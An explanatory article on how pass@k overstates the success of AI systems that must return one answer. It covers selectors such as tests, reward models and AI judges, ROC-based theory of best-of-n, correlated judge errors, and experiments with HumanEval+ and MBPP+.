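# When pass@k scores mislead: AI systems that must choose one answer from many

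## What pass@k measures and what it leaves out

Pass@k measures how often an AI system solves a task when given k attempts. A grader checks each output, and the task counts as solved if at least one is correct. Researchers use the score mainly for language models that write programs or solve mathematics problems. These models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct output on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

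People who use such a system usually receive one output. A programmer merges one patch and a student hands in one answer, and neither has the grader's answer key. If the system produces ten candidates, a set of tests, another AI model, a vote, or the user has to choose among them. When that choice is wrong, the user gets a wrong output on a task that pass@k counts as solved. The score is therefore an upper limit on the success rate from choosing among those k outputs, and the actual rate may be far lower.

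### From one task to a benchmark

Take a single task, and let p be the probability that one output is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1 this is p, or pass@1, and the score rises quickly as k increases. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026), a blog post by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this with a twenty-sided die that "passes" on one particular number. The die has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

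A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values. Averaging p over the tasks first and putting that average into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too high a result when k is greater than 1 and the tasks differ in difficulty. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so making an easy task easier adds almost nothing to the benchmark's score and doesn't help with the hard tasks.

Calculating pass@10 from the average pass@1 can greatly overstate it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that presented OpenAI's programming model Codex, includes three problems that a single Codex output solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.358, which gives a pass@10 of 98.8%. Calculated separately for each problem, the pass@10 values are almost exactly 100%, 84.5% and 4.9%, which average to 63.1%. The estimate is also too high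 on the whole benchmark. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.81%, which gives an estimated pass@10 of about 97%, but Chen and colleagues measured 46.81%. Even with 100 attempts per problem, the score was only 72.31%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how hard tasks shape the pass@k curve. On any one task, the probability that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k grows. Over a whole benchmark, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls only as a power law, k^(−b). They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), meaning that the benchmark has a thick enough tail of nearly impossible tasks. At large k, further gains in the score therefore come almost entirely from tasks on which a correct output is rare.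 On the Codex problem with p = 0.005, a hundred attempts produce at least one correct program 39% of the time, and a system that must choose one answer then usually has to find a single correct program among 99 wrong ones.

### Estimating the score

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate exactly k outputs per task and see whether any is correct, but luck then has a large effect on the result. Chen and colleagues instead generated n outputs per task, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. They then calculated how often a random draw of k from those n would include at least one correct output:

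pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to draw k outputs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those draws that contain only wrong outputs. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used n = 200 with k up to 100 and averaged the result over all tasks.

Suppose a model produces 10 outputs for a task, 2 of them correct, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to draw 5 outputs from the 10, and 56 of those draws miss both correct outputs. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Someone who picks one of the 10 outputs at random is right 20% of the time.

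Putting the observed share of correct outputs into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average, and that their own estimator is unbiased. Their estimator needs at least k outputs per task, so researchers have to extrapolate for larger k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this by fitting a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities.

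Another criticism of pass@k is purely statistical and separate from the problem of choosing. In *Don't Pass@k*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that the score ranks models unreliably when samples are few. They ranked eleven models by average accuracy over 80 trials, then measured how many trials each method needed to settle on the same ranking. On one mathematics contest, their Bayesian estimate needed about 44 trials and pass@k about 70; on another, they needed 27 and 49. More trials make the rankings more stable but don't help a user choose, because even a perfectly measured pass@k doesn't show which output is correct.

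### Codex and AlphaCode

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 for systems that turn pseudocode into programs. Chen and colleagues adopted it in 2021 for HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, which are automatic checks of what a program returns. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. That method fails because programs with very different text can do the same job.

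The Codex paper acknowledges that pass@k differs from practical use. It describes the score as the best of k samples, "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests", and gives autocomplete as a case without an oracle. An autocomplete tool has no unit tests for what the programmer is about to write, and it should show only one completion to avoid overwhelming the user.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also tests how often a model is right when it must return one sample from many. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct on 77.5%. Returning the sample with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the one whose words the model rated most likely on average, gave a correct answer on 44.5%. The paper presents this as a sign that simple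 ranking rules can find accurate code. It also shows how much such rules can miss, since on another 33% of the problems the rule returned a wrong sample when a correct one was available. Other rules did worse in tests on the main Codex model. Ranking by total rather than mean log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random.

Choosing by tests worked much better. In APPS, a collection of coding-contest problems, each problem includes three example inputs and outputs. On the introductory problems, a single Codex sample was correct 4.14% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 samples was correct on 25.02% of problems. Drawing one sample from those that passed the three examples solved 22.78%.

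The paper also shows that tuning a system for pass@100 can make a single output less reliable. Temperature controls how varied a model's outputs are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a varied set of outputs is more likely to include a correct one.

A year later, Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a system that entered programming contests, where wrong submissions are penalized. Their measure, n@k, lets the system generate k programs but submit only n of them to the hidden tests. The system may choose those n using only information that a human contestant would have. Their main setting was 10@k. Ordinary pass@k is the special case k@k, which they called an upper bound.

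AlphaCode chose its ten submissions in two steps. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, so it ran the remaining programs on extra inputs generated by a separate model and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways. With a million samples per problem, the best system solved 34.2% of the validation problems. When the system submitted ten samples at random, generating more samples did not help. With filtering and grouping, the solve rate rose steadily as the number of samples grew, though Li and colleagues reported that it was still far below what perfect selection would achieve.

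Later models have long surpassed both sets of results, but the way of measuring has lasted. Even 10@k is a lenient measure for a system that must give a user one answer, because the contest server reports which of the ten submissions was right.

### Terms for the gap

Suppose a model receives 100 bug reports and writes five patches for each. The first patch is correct for 40 reports, so pass@1 is 40%. At least one of the five is correct for 70 reports, so pass@5 is 70%. The system runs the project's tests on the patches and returns the first one that passes. At least one patch passes for 60 reports, and the returned patch is correct for 50 of them. For the other 40 reports, no patch passes, so the system returns the first patch, which is correct for 5 of them.

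The tests are the selector here, the thing that picks the final output from the candidates. The selected success rate is the share of reports for which the system returns a correct patch, 55%. An oracle selector is an imaginary one that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, and its success rate is pass@5, or 70%. The oracle gap is the distance from a stated baseline, normally pass@1, up to that ceiling: 30 points. Recovery is the share of the gap that the real selector gains:

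recovery = (selected success rate − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1),

which is 15/30, or 50%. A wrong patch that passes the tests is a false positive. Ten of the 100 reports ended with one, so the accepted-but-wrong rate is 10%. A distractor is any wrong candidate that looks right to the selector.

This formula for recovery follows Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They had a small model write eight patches for each of 500 real software problems, then had AI critics and comparators choose among them. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared selectors on fixed pools, meaning that every selector chose from the same stored candidates, so any difference in the results must come from the selection. Hu lists the any-of-k figure next to the real selectors but marks it as not deployable.

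| Source | Tasks | k | Selector | pass@1 | Selected success rate | pass@k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval | 100 | Mean log-probability | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | APPS, introductory | 1,000 | Three example tests | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% | 89% |
| Hu | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 5 | Public tests | 72.33% | 80.47% | 84.07% | 69% |
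| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 8 | AI critics and comparators | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

The HumanEval and SWE-bench rows have nearly the same pass@k, 77.5% and 79.0%, but a user would have received a correct program 44.5% of the time on HumanEval and 76.4% on SWE-bench. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison does not rank the selectors, but it does show that pass@k alone is a poor guide to how often a user gets a correct program.

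Recovery figures depend on the baseline. Chen and colleagues also report 32.2% for a single Codex-S sample at temperature 0.8, and against that baseline the log-probability rule recovers 27% of the gap rather than 17%. Recovery can also be negative, because a selector may replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that an AI selector did 1.68 points worse than keeping the first answer.

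The oracle gap is different from the generation-verification gap, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines as pass@k minus the selected success rate. In the bug-report example, the generation-verification gap is 15 points, the part of the oracle gap that the selector failed to recover.

### Selectors in use

The usual selector for programs is a set of tests, which may come with the task or be written by a model. Formal proofs can go through a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. When the answer is a number or a letter, the system can return the most common answer among the candidates, a method called self-consistency. Developers can also train a reward model, often on human preferences, to predict how good an output is. Sampling n candidates and returning the one with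 the highest score is called best-of-n. A general-purpose language model can also judge the candidates, either by grading them one at a time or by comparing them in pairs. Often the selector is a person who reads the candidates and picks one.

Researchers call a selector a verifier if it scores or accepts each candidate separately, as tests and reward models do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues treat Lean as an oracle verifier, but one with limited use because it cannot process every mathematical proof. They class AI judges and reward models as weak verifiers, which give noisy scores and many false positives, and they describe human checking as expensive, noisy and hard to scale. When a selector makes mistakes, 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer gives the success rate, and the correct formula has to include the selector's error rates.

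### What pass@k is good for

Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct solution at all. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses it to measure the limits of a model's ability because best-of-n and voting can overlook correct solutions that the model found. This seems reasonable for a researcher studying the model, who does not want the selector's mistakes in the measurement. The argument is weaker when correct answers are easy to guess. Blind guessing on a question with four options has a pass@10 of 94%, even though it shows no ability to solve the question.

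The score is also useful for deciding what to fix. In the software-repair experiment, 89% of the problems that the system failed to solve had no correct patch among the eight, so a better selector could have solved at most 11% of them. Selection mattered even less on Hu's science questions. All five candidates gave the same answer in 87.5% of the pools, and the oracle gap was only 3 points, so a selector would hardly be worth building. A very low score can also reveal a faulty test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is probably broken.

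Pass@k can describe real use when a reliable checker is available and failed attempts do little harm. In a search for a formal proof, for example, the system can discard every attempt that Lean rejects and return the first one it accepts. Brooker's post criticizes pass@k but makes the same exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, where users need consistency.

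A checker's reliability has to be tested. Li and colleagues took 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had apparently solved and, for each, read one program that had passed every test. About 30% of those programs were wrong. On APPS the share was 60%. Adding many more tests to their own benchmark, and dropping problems with too few, cut the share there from 62% to 4%. The any-of-k score on HumanEval and APPS is based on the same tests, so some wrong programs were counted as successes.

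## What theory says about selector error and the number of candidates

A selector that makes mistakes puts an upper limit on the success rate, and generating more candidates does not raise that limit. The limit depends on how often the model is right and on how many wrong candidates the selector accepts.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system generates k answers and returns an accepted one at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns one of the k at random.

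Out of 1,000 answers, about 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts 45 of the correct answers and 95 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct 45 times in 140, or 32.1% of the time. A larger k makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one answer but doesn't change that proportion.

| k | pass@k | Selected success rate | Accepted-but-wrong rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
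| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% | – |
| 5 | 22.6% | 17.3% | 35.9% | 70% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 30.6% | 64.5% | 43% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 29% |

Between k = 5 and k = 100, pass@k rises by 77 points, while the selected success rate rises by 15. Recovery falls from 70% to 29% even though the verifier stays the same, so comparing two selectors by their recovery at different values of k can be misleading.

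The accepted-but-wrong rate matters most for a system that may return nothing when the verifier rejects every candidate. With one attempt, such a system returns an approved wrong answer 9.5% of the time and usually returns nothing. With a hundred attempts, the verifier almost always accepts at least one candidate, and the system returns an approved wrong answer about two times in three.

The plausibility of the wrong answers has a large effect on the ceiling. If the verifier accepts only 1% of them, the success rate at large k approaches 82.6%. If they are more convincing and it accepts 30%, the ceiling is 13.6%. Catching more of the correct answers helps much less. Accepting all of them, while still accepting 10% of the wrong ones, raises the ceiling only from 32.1% to 34.5%. Halving the false positive rate to 5% instead raises it to 48.6%.

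The ceiling also depends on how hard the question is. On a question the model answers correctly half the time, the original verifier's ceiling is 90%.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Reward models and many AI judges give a score, so a developer who wants a yes or no has to set a threshold. A strict threshold accepts few wrong answers but also rejects many correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, T(F), describes this trade-off by giving the largest share T of correct answers that the verifier can accept at each false positive rate F. The curve ends at (1, 1), where the verifier accepts everything. Random scores give T(F) = F, and a perfect verifier accepts every correct answer at F = 0.

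Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that on any one question the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p and this curve. With k candidates (they write N), it is

1 − (1 − p) · k · ∫ ψ(F)^(k−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Here ψ(F) is the probability that a new candidate scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. Its first part covers wrong candidates and its second part correct ones. Best-of-n fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other k − 1. The score of a random wrong candidate is equally likely to correspond to any F between 0 and 1, so the integral gives the probability that this candidate beats the others. The integral is multiplied by k because any of the k candidates could be the winner, and by 1 − p because that is the probability that each one is wrong.

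For a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. For the verifier in the worked example, it gives the selected success rates in the table if straight lines join the points of the curve, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

As k grows, ψ(F)^(k−1) shrinks to almost nothing except near F = 0, so only the strict end of the curve still matters. If the curve starts at T(0) = 0, accuracy approaches

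s·p / (s·p + 1 − p),

where s is the slope of the curve at the origin. In the worked example, s is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer ever does, then T(0) is above zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

With only two candidates, the result depends instead on the area under the curve, A, which equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Going from one candidate to two adds p(1 − p)(2A − 1) to the success rate.

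A selector's success rate with many candidates therefore can't be predicted from its success rate with a few. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones has the same area under the ROC curve as the verifier in the worked example (0.9), and the same success rate with two candidates (8.8%). With five candidates, it succeeds 19.3% of the time and the verifier in the worked example 17.3%, a difference that a small benchmark could easily miss. With a hundred, the rates are 98.3% and 32.1%.

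Dorner and colleagues proved a general version. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of candidates n, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy matches the first one's as closely as one likes up to n candidates. With more candidates, the accuracy of one goes to 0% and that of the other to 100%. A developer who has measured best-of-n accuracy only up to 16 candidates therefore can't reliably extrapolate to larger numbers.

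Accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows, but only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. When the curve is concave, a higher-scoring answer is never less likely to be correct. Suppose that the verifier ranks one wrong answer in a hundred above everything else, while the overall rates stay at 90% and 10%. Best-of-n accuracy then peaks at 26.8% with about 20 candidates, drops to 13.3% with 100 and approaches zero as more are added, because a large enough pool nearly always contains one of these wrong answers.

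A system can also use rejection sampling, which generates answers one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. In the worked example, this takes 7.1 answers on average and succeeds 32.1% of the time, while best-of-7 succeeds 21.2% of the time. For concave curves, Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling is never worse than best-of-n when both use the same number of answers on average, and that their success rates approach the same limit as that number grows. In practice, though, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the number of answers it needs varies.

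Training against a flawed verifier may have the same limit as selecting answers with one. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model pass a fixed verifier, with a penalty for departing from the original model that approaches zero, the optimal trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling.

Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using Qwen3 and Llama models both to answer and to verify. For a handful of questions, they sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close, within one percentage point on a question they examined in detail. Because they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to simulate the selection, this agreement confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can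 forecast results on new data.

On another question, several verifiers gave nearly identical results for up to three candidates and then diverged. The same pattern appeared across all of GSM8K, where a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one with few candidates but fell behind with many. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-n for the same amount of compute on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, but its advantage disappeared as the number of candidates grew.

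### Graded quality

Summaries and chat replies can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed selection for this case. Each response has a true quality, which the system can't see, and a score from a reward model. The reward model's error, ε², is the mean squared difference between the two over the responses the generator typically produces. The aim is to match some ideal policy, meaning a better way of answering the same prompt. The system's regret is how far its quality falls short of that policy's.

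Regret also depends on coverage, which is how readily the generator produces the responses the ideal policy would give. It is measured by C, the ratio of the ideal policy's probability for a response to the generator's, averaged over the ideal policy's responses. C is 1 when the two behave identically and grows as good responses from the generator become rarer. If a question has right and wrong answers, and the ideal policy gives only the correct ones in the same proportions as the generator, C is 1/p, or 20 in the worked example.

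Huang and colleagues proved that no selection method can guarantee regret below a certain level, even with unlimited samples. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible for that generator, there is a true quality function and a reward model with error ε² for which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With C = 16 and a typical scoring error of 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1. The limit exists because different true quality functions are consistent with the same scores.

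Best-of-n has a further problem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on its regret is

C/k + √(k·ε²).

As k grows, the first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term rises. Suppose that one response in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score, so the selector picks one whenever the pool contains any. Such responses hardly change ε², which is an average over ordinary outputs, but a pool of ten contains at least one about 1% of the time, and a pool of a thousand does 63% of the time.

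Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the regret does grow with √k, so the second term isn't just the result of a loose proof. Even with the best possible k, the upper bound on best-of-n's regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the reward model's typical error to an eighth would divide the lower bound by eight but the upper bound by only four. Developers can't easily tell where the turning point lies, and it may differ from prompt to prompt.

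Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far a high score can favor a response. It works in three steps:

1. The method draws a batch of responses and scores them.
2. It computes a cutoff λ. Responses that score below λ get a weight of zero, and the others get (score − λ)/β, where the developer chooses β. The method sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

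A rare response with an inflated score gets a larger weight, but the weight is capped, so the response stays rare in the output. With the right β, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and the guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers seldom know, so they have to find β by trial and error.

Huang and colleagues tested this with four reward models on GSM8K, on the MATH set of harder problems, and on mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. They drew 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from those. When a small model, Phi-3-Mini, generated the responses and the weakest reward model selected among them, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single response. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, about the size of its margin of error. With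 the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%.

Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the new method, because the experimenters picked the best β for it and left best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. They suspect the differences were small because all the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which the theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen k is already close to optimal.

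*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) combines coverage with the ROC analysis for right-or-wrong answers. They measured how far a system falls short of the best policy whose C stays under some bound, and how this shortfall changes as the bound loosens. At first the shortfall grows, because the ideal policy improves faster than the real system can. In a middle range it may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and after that it stays flat.

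For a system that returns the first accepted answer, the flat part begins when the bound passes 1/p. The shortfall there is (1 − p)(1 − p·J/a), where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and a is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. In the worked example, J is 0.8 and a is 0.14, so the shortfall is 67.9 points. Having the generator produce more varied answers would not reduce it.

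### Win-rate instead of average quality

The case against best-of-n depends on how one measures error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that mean squared error is a poor measure. (Block also co-wrote the earlier paper.) Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n returns. And because developers train most reward models on comparisons, in which a person or model picks the better of two responses, there may be no true numerical quality to compare the scores with.

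They use two other measures. Pairwise error is roughly the probability that the reward model picks the wrong one of two typical responses. Win-rate is the probability that the returned response beats a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting as half.

On these measures, the regret of best-of-n is at most about k times the pairwise error, plus a term for the part of the ideal policy that k samples can't reach. Sriraman and Block also proved that, in general, no method can beat the best balance of these two terms, so best-of-n with a well-chosen k is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

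Too large a k still does harm. Choosing the best of k candidates can make a response at most k times as likely as it was under the generator, so it can multiply the rate of misjudged pairs by up to k. If the reward model misjudges 1% of typical pairs, this lowers the win rate by at most 10 points at k = 10. At k = 100 the bound reaches 100 points and no longer guarantees anything.

The two papers are compatible because the worst cases of Huang and colleagues depend on rare responses whose quality is far from what the reward model predicts, and rare responses barely affect a win-rate. Whether win-rate or average quality is the better measure depends on the use. A chatbot that usually gives the preferred reply has a high win-rate even if one reply in a hundred is disastrous, so someone who cares about that one reply should look at average quality. For right-or-wrong answers, which are what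 pass@k counts, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal on both.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler safeguard against large k. It draws k candidates and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. In the example with the persuasive wrong answers, choosing at random from the top tenth of a very large pool succeeds about 31% of the time, while best-of-n's success rate falls to zero. Because the developer still has to choose M, Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever a large k is not a concern.

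### Coverage and identifiability

More samples can't supply the information a selector needs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved this by separating coverage from identifiability. Coverage, in their simpler sense, is the chance that the pool contains a useful candidate. Identifiability means the selector has evidence that distinguishes useful candidates from the rest.

In the paper's first proposition, exactly one of M options is wrong, and the generator picks each option with equal probability. For any two options A and B, a selector that beats chance must choose B more than half the time when A is wrong, and A more than half the time when B is wrong. But the distribution of samples doesn't depend on which option is wrong, so the selector behaves the same way in both cases and can't meet both requirements, however many samples it gets.

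In this puzzle, a random pick is usually right when M is large, so the selector's lack of information lowers accuracy only slightly. It lowers accuracy far more if exactly one option in 100 is right. With 500 samples, pass@k is then 99.3%, but a selector with no outside information is right 1% of the time on average. Doing better requires outside information, which can come from running the program, checking the proof or asking a reviewer who knows the subject.

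A system that works in steps may need more than a way to check finished answers. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the example of finding inputs that make a logic circuit output "true". Checking a complete set of inputs is quick, but deciding whether a partial set can still be completed is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known.

Their main positive result is that a weak signal can be enough if repeated independently. Suppose a comparator, shown a correct and a wrong candidate, picks the correct one with probability at least ½ + σ. By a standard inequality, the majority of r independent votes gets the pair wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). The full procedure first runs m critics on each candidate. Each critic rejects a wrong candidate with probability at least β and never rejects a correct one. The comparator then votes r times on every pair of surviving candidates,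 and the procedure outputs the candidate that wins the most pairings.

If every correct survivor beats every wrong survivor, the overall winner must be correct. There are fewer than k² pairs to get right, so the probability of failure is at most

(probability that no candidate is correct) + k² · (1 − β)^m · e^(−2rσ²).

With eight candidates, no critics and a comparator that is right 60% of the time, bringing the second term below 5% takes 359 votes per pair, or about 10,000 comparisons in all. A comparator that is right 90% of the time needs 23 votes per pair. The bound is conservative and fewer votes would probably be enough, but the number required grows with 1/σ², so amplifying a barely informative judge takes many comparisons.

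Critics that sometimes reject correct candidates add another term, m times their rate of false rejection. Past some point, adding critics removes more correct answers than wrong ones. In a task with several steps, the failure probabilities can add up, so a 1% risk at each of 20 steps allows a total risk of up to 20%. More samples or votes won't help with a question the generator can never answer correctly.

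### Votes that share errors

Independent votes are hard to get, because a judge that misreads a pair of answers once may well misread it the same way the next time. In the extreme case, a judge is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the other 40%. A single vote is then right 60% of the time, and so is the majority of 101 votes. If a second judge's votes were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. The theorem excludes the first judge because it requires more than 50% accuracy on every pair, but both judges would average 60% on a test of single votes.

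In practice, repeating a comparison seems to stop adding new information quickly. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model compare the patches in one fixed pool, one vote per pair led to a correct patch on 75.48% of tasks, three votes on 76.16%, five on 76.19% and fifteen on 75.89%. The pool's pass@8 was 79.0%, so better selection could still have raised the score.

Using several different judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave ten AI judges pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The ten were five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.206. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

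n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which here is about 3.5. As n grows this number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. A group of eleven that combined small open models with leading ones gave the most independent evidence, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But on one of the two datasets, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time,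 against 91.5% for the larger group, so a developer choosing a panel has to weigh accuracy as well as independence.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger effect, with nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so even a unanimous vote would have approved a wrong answer on those items. If the judges' errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

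### What the models assume

The ROC formulas apply to one question at a time and, like the pass@k formula, give misleading results when applied to a benchmark's average p. The ROC curve also varies between questions and between generators. A stronger model may make fewer but more convincing mistakes, so a curve measured on a weaker model's mistakes may overstate how well the selector will work on the stronger model's answers.

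The formulas also assume a fixed selector that scores each candidate without regard to the others. This assumption suits a test suite or a reward model. But a person reading twenty patches may start to skim, and an AI judge that sees all the candidates in one prompt may rate each one differently depending on the others. Such selectors have no single ROC curve that holds for every k, so the formulas can't predict how well they will choose from a longer list.

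The formulas also idealize samples as independent draws from the same distribution. A coding agent that reads the error messages from its first attempt before making a second doesn't sample this way. Its later attempts may be better, or they may repeat the same misunderstanding, and the formulas cover neither case.

Finally, the formulas treat the success probabilities as known. When researchers estimate them from a few samples, part of an oracle gap can be noise. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) found this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, which studies the related problem of choosing which model should answer. They trained five copies of a model that differed only in random seed, collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems, and counted the problems that a copy solved at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best copy for each problem in hindsight appeared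 to add 11.3 points over the best single copy. After they shuffled the answers among the copies, which erased any real difference between them, the gap was still 9.6 points on average.

The slope s is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the few wrong answers that get the highest scores. A verifier that accepts none of 100 wrong answers in a test could still have a false positive rate of 3%. In the worked example, that rate would limit success to 61%, no matter how many candidates the system generated.

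## Experiments with tests that choose among short programs

Short programming problems are good for measuring how much a flawed selector hurts performance. Researchers sample many programs for each problem, use a small set of tests to choose one, and grade the choice with a larger set that the selector never uses. A program that passes the small set but fails the larger one is a false positive.

HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of simple Python tasks, suit this design because both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, that keep the problems and add many more tests. Experimenters can use the original tests to choose a program and the extended tests to judge whether it is correct.

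### Weaker models and false positives

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran this experiment in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command family, and collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each. The system they studied uses rejection sampling, which means it generates programs until one passes the original tests and returns that program. With no limit on attempts, its success rate on a problem equals the share of passing programs that are correct.

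Models with lower accuracy on single attempts had a larger share of their passing programs fail the extended tests, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. For some models, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models can't match the accuracy of one GPT-4o sample however many programs they generate.

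This doesn't prove that weaker models make more deceptive mistakes. Suppose the tests let through 10% of wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. About 2% of passing programs would then be wrong for a model that is right 80% of the time, compared with 29% for a model that is right 20% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the problems less well, but a similar trend would appear even if they didn't.

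Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct. The link between a model's ability and its false positives was stronger on these problems.

The researchers read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. Another program wrongly dropped duplicates when sorting a list of number words, and a third was too slow on large inputs. A few failures are debatable. For one problem, the extended tests require a program to return an empty list when given one, so a program that raised an error was counted as wrong.

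The models date from 2024 or earlier, and people wrote the tests. Selecting among attempts helps newer models little on these problems. In one of Hu's runs, the open model Qwen3.6-35B solved 138 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems on its first attempt, and five attempts raised the total only to 144. The ranking of models is therefore out of date, but the reason a weak model can't catch up still applies wherever the tests accept wrong programs.

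### Why later passes are less trustworthy

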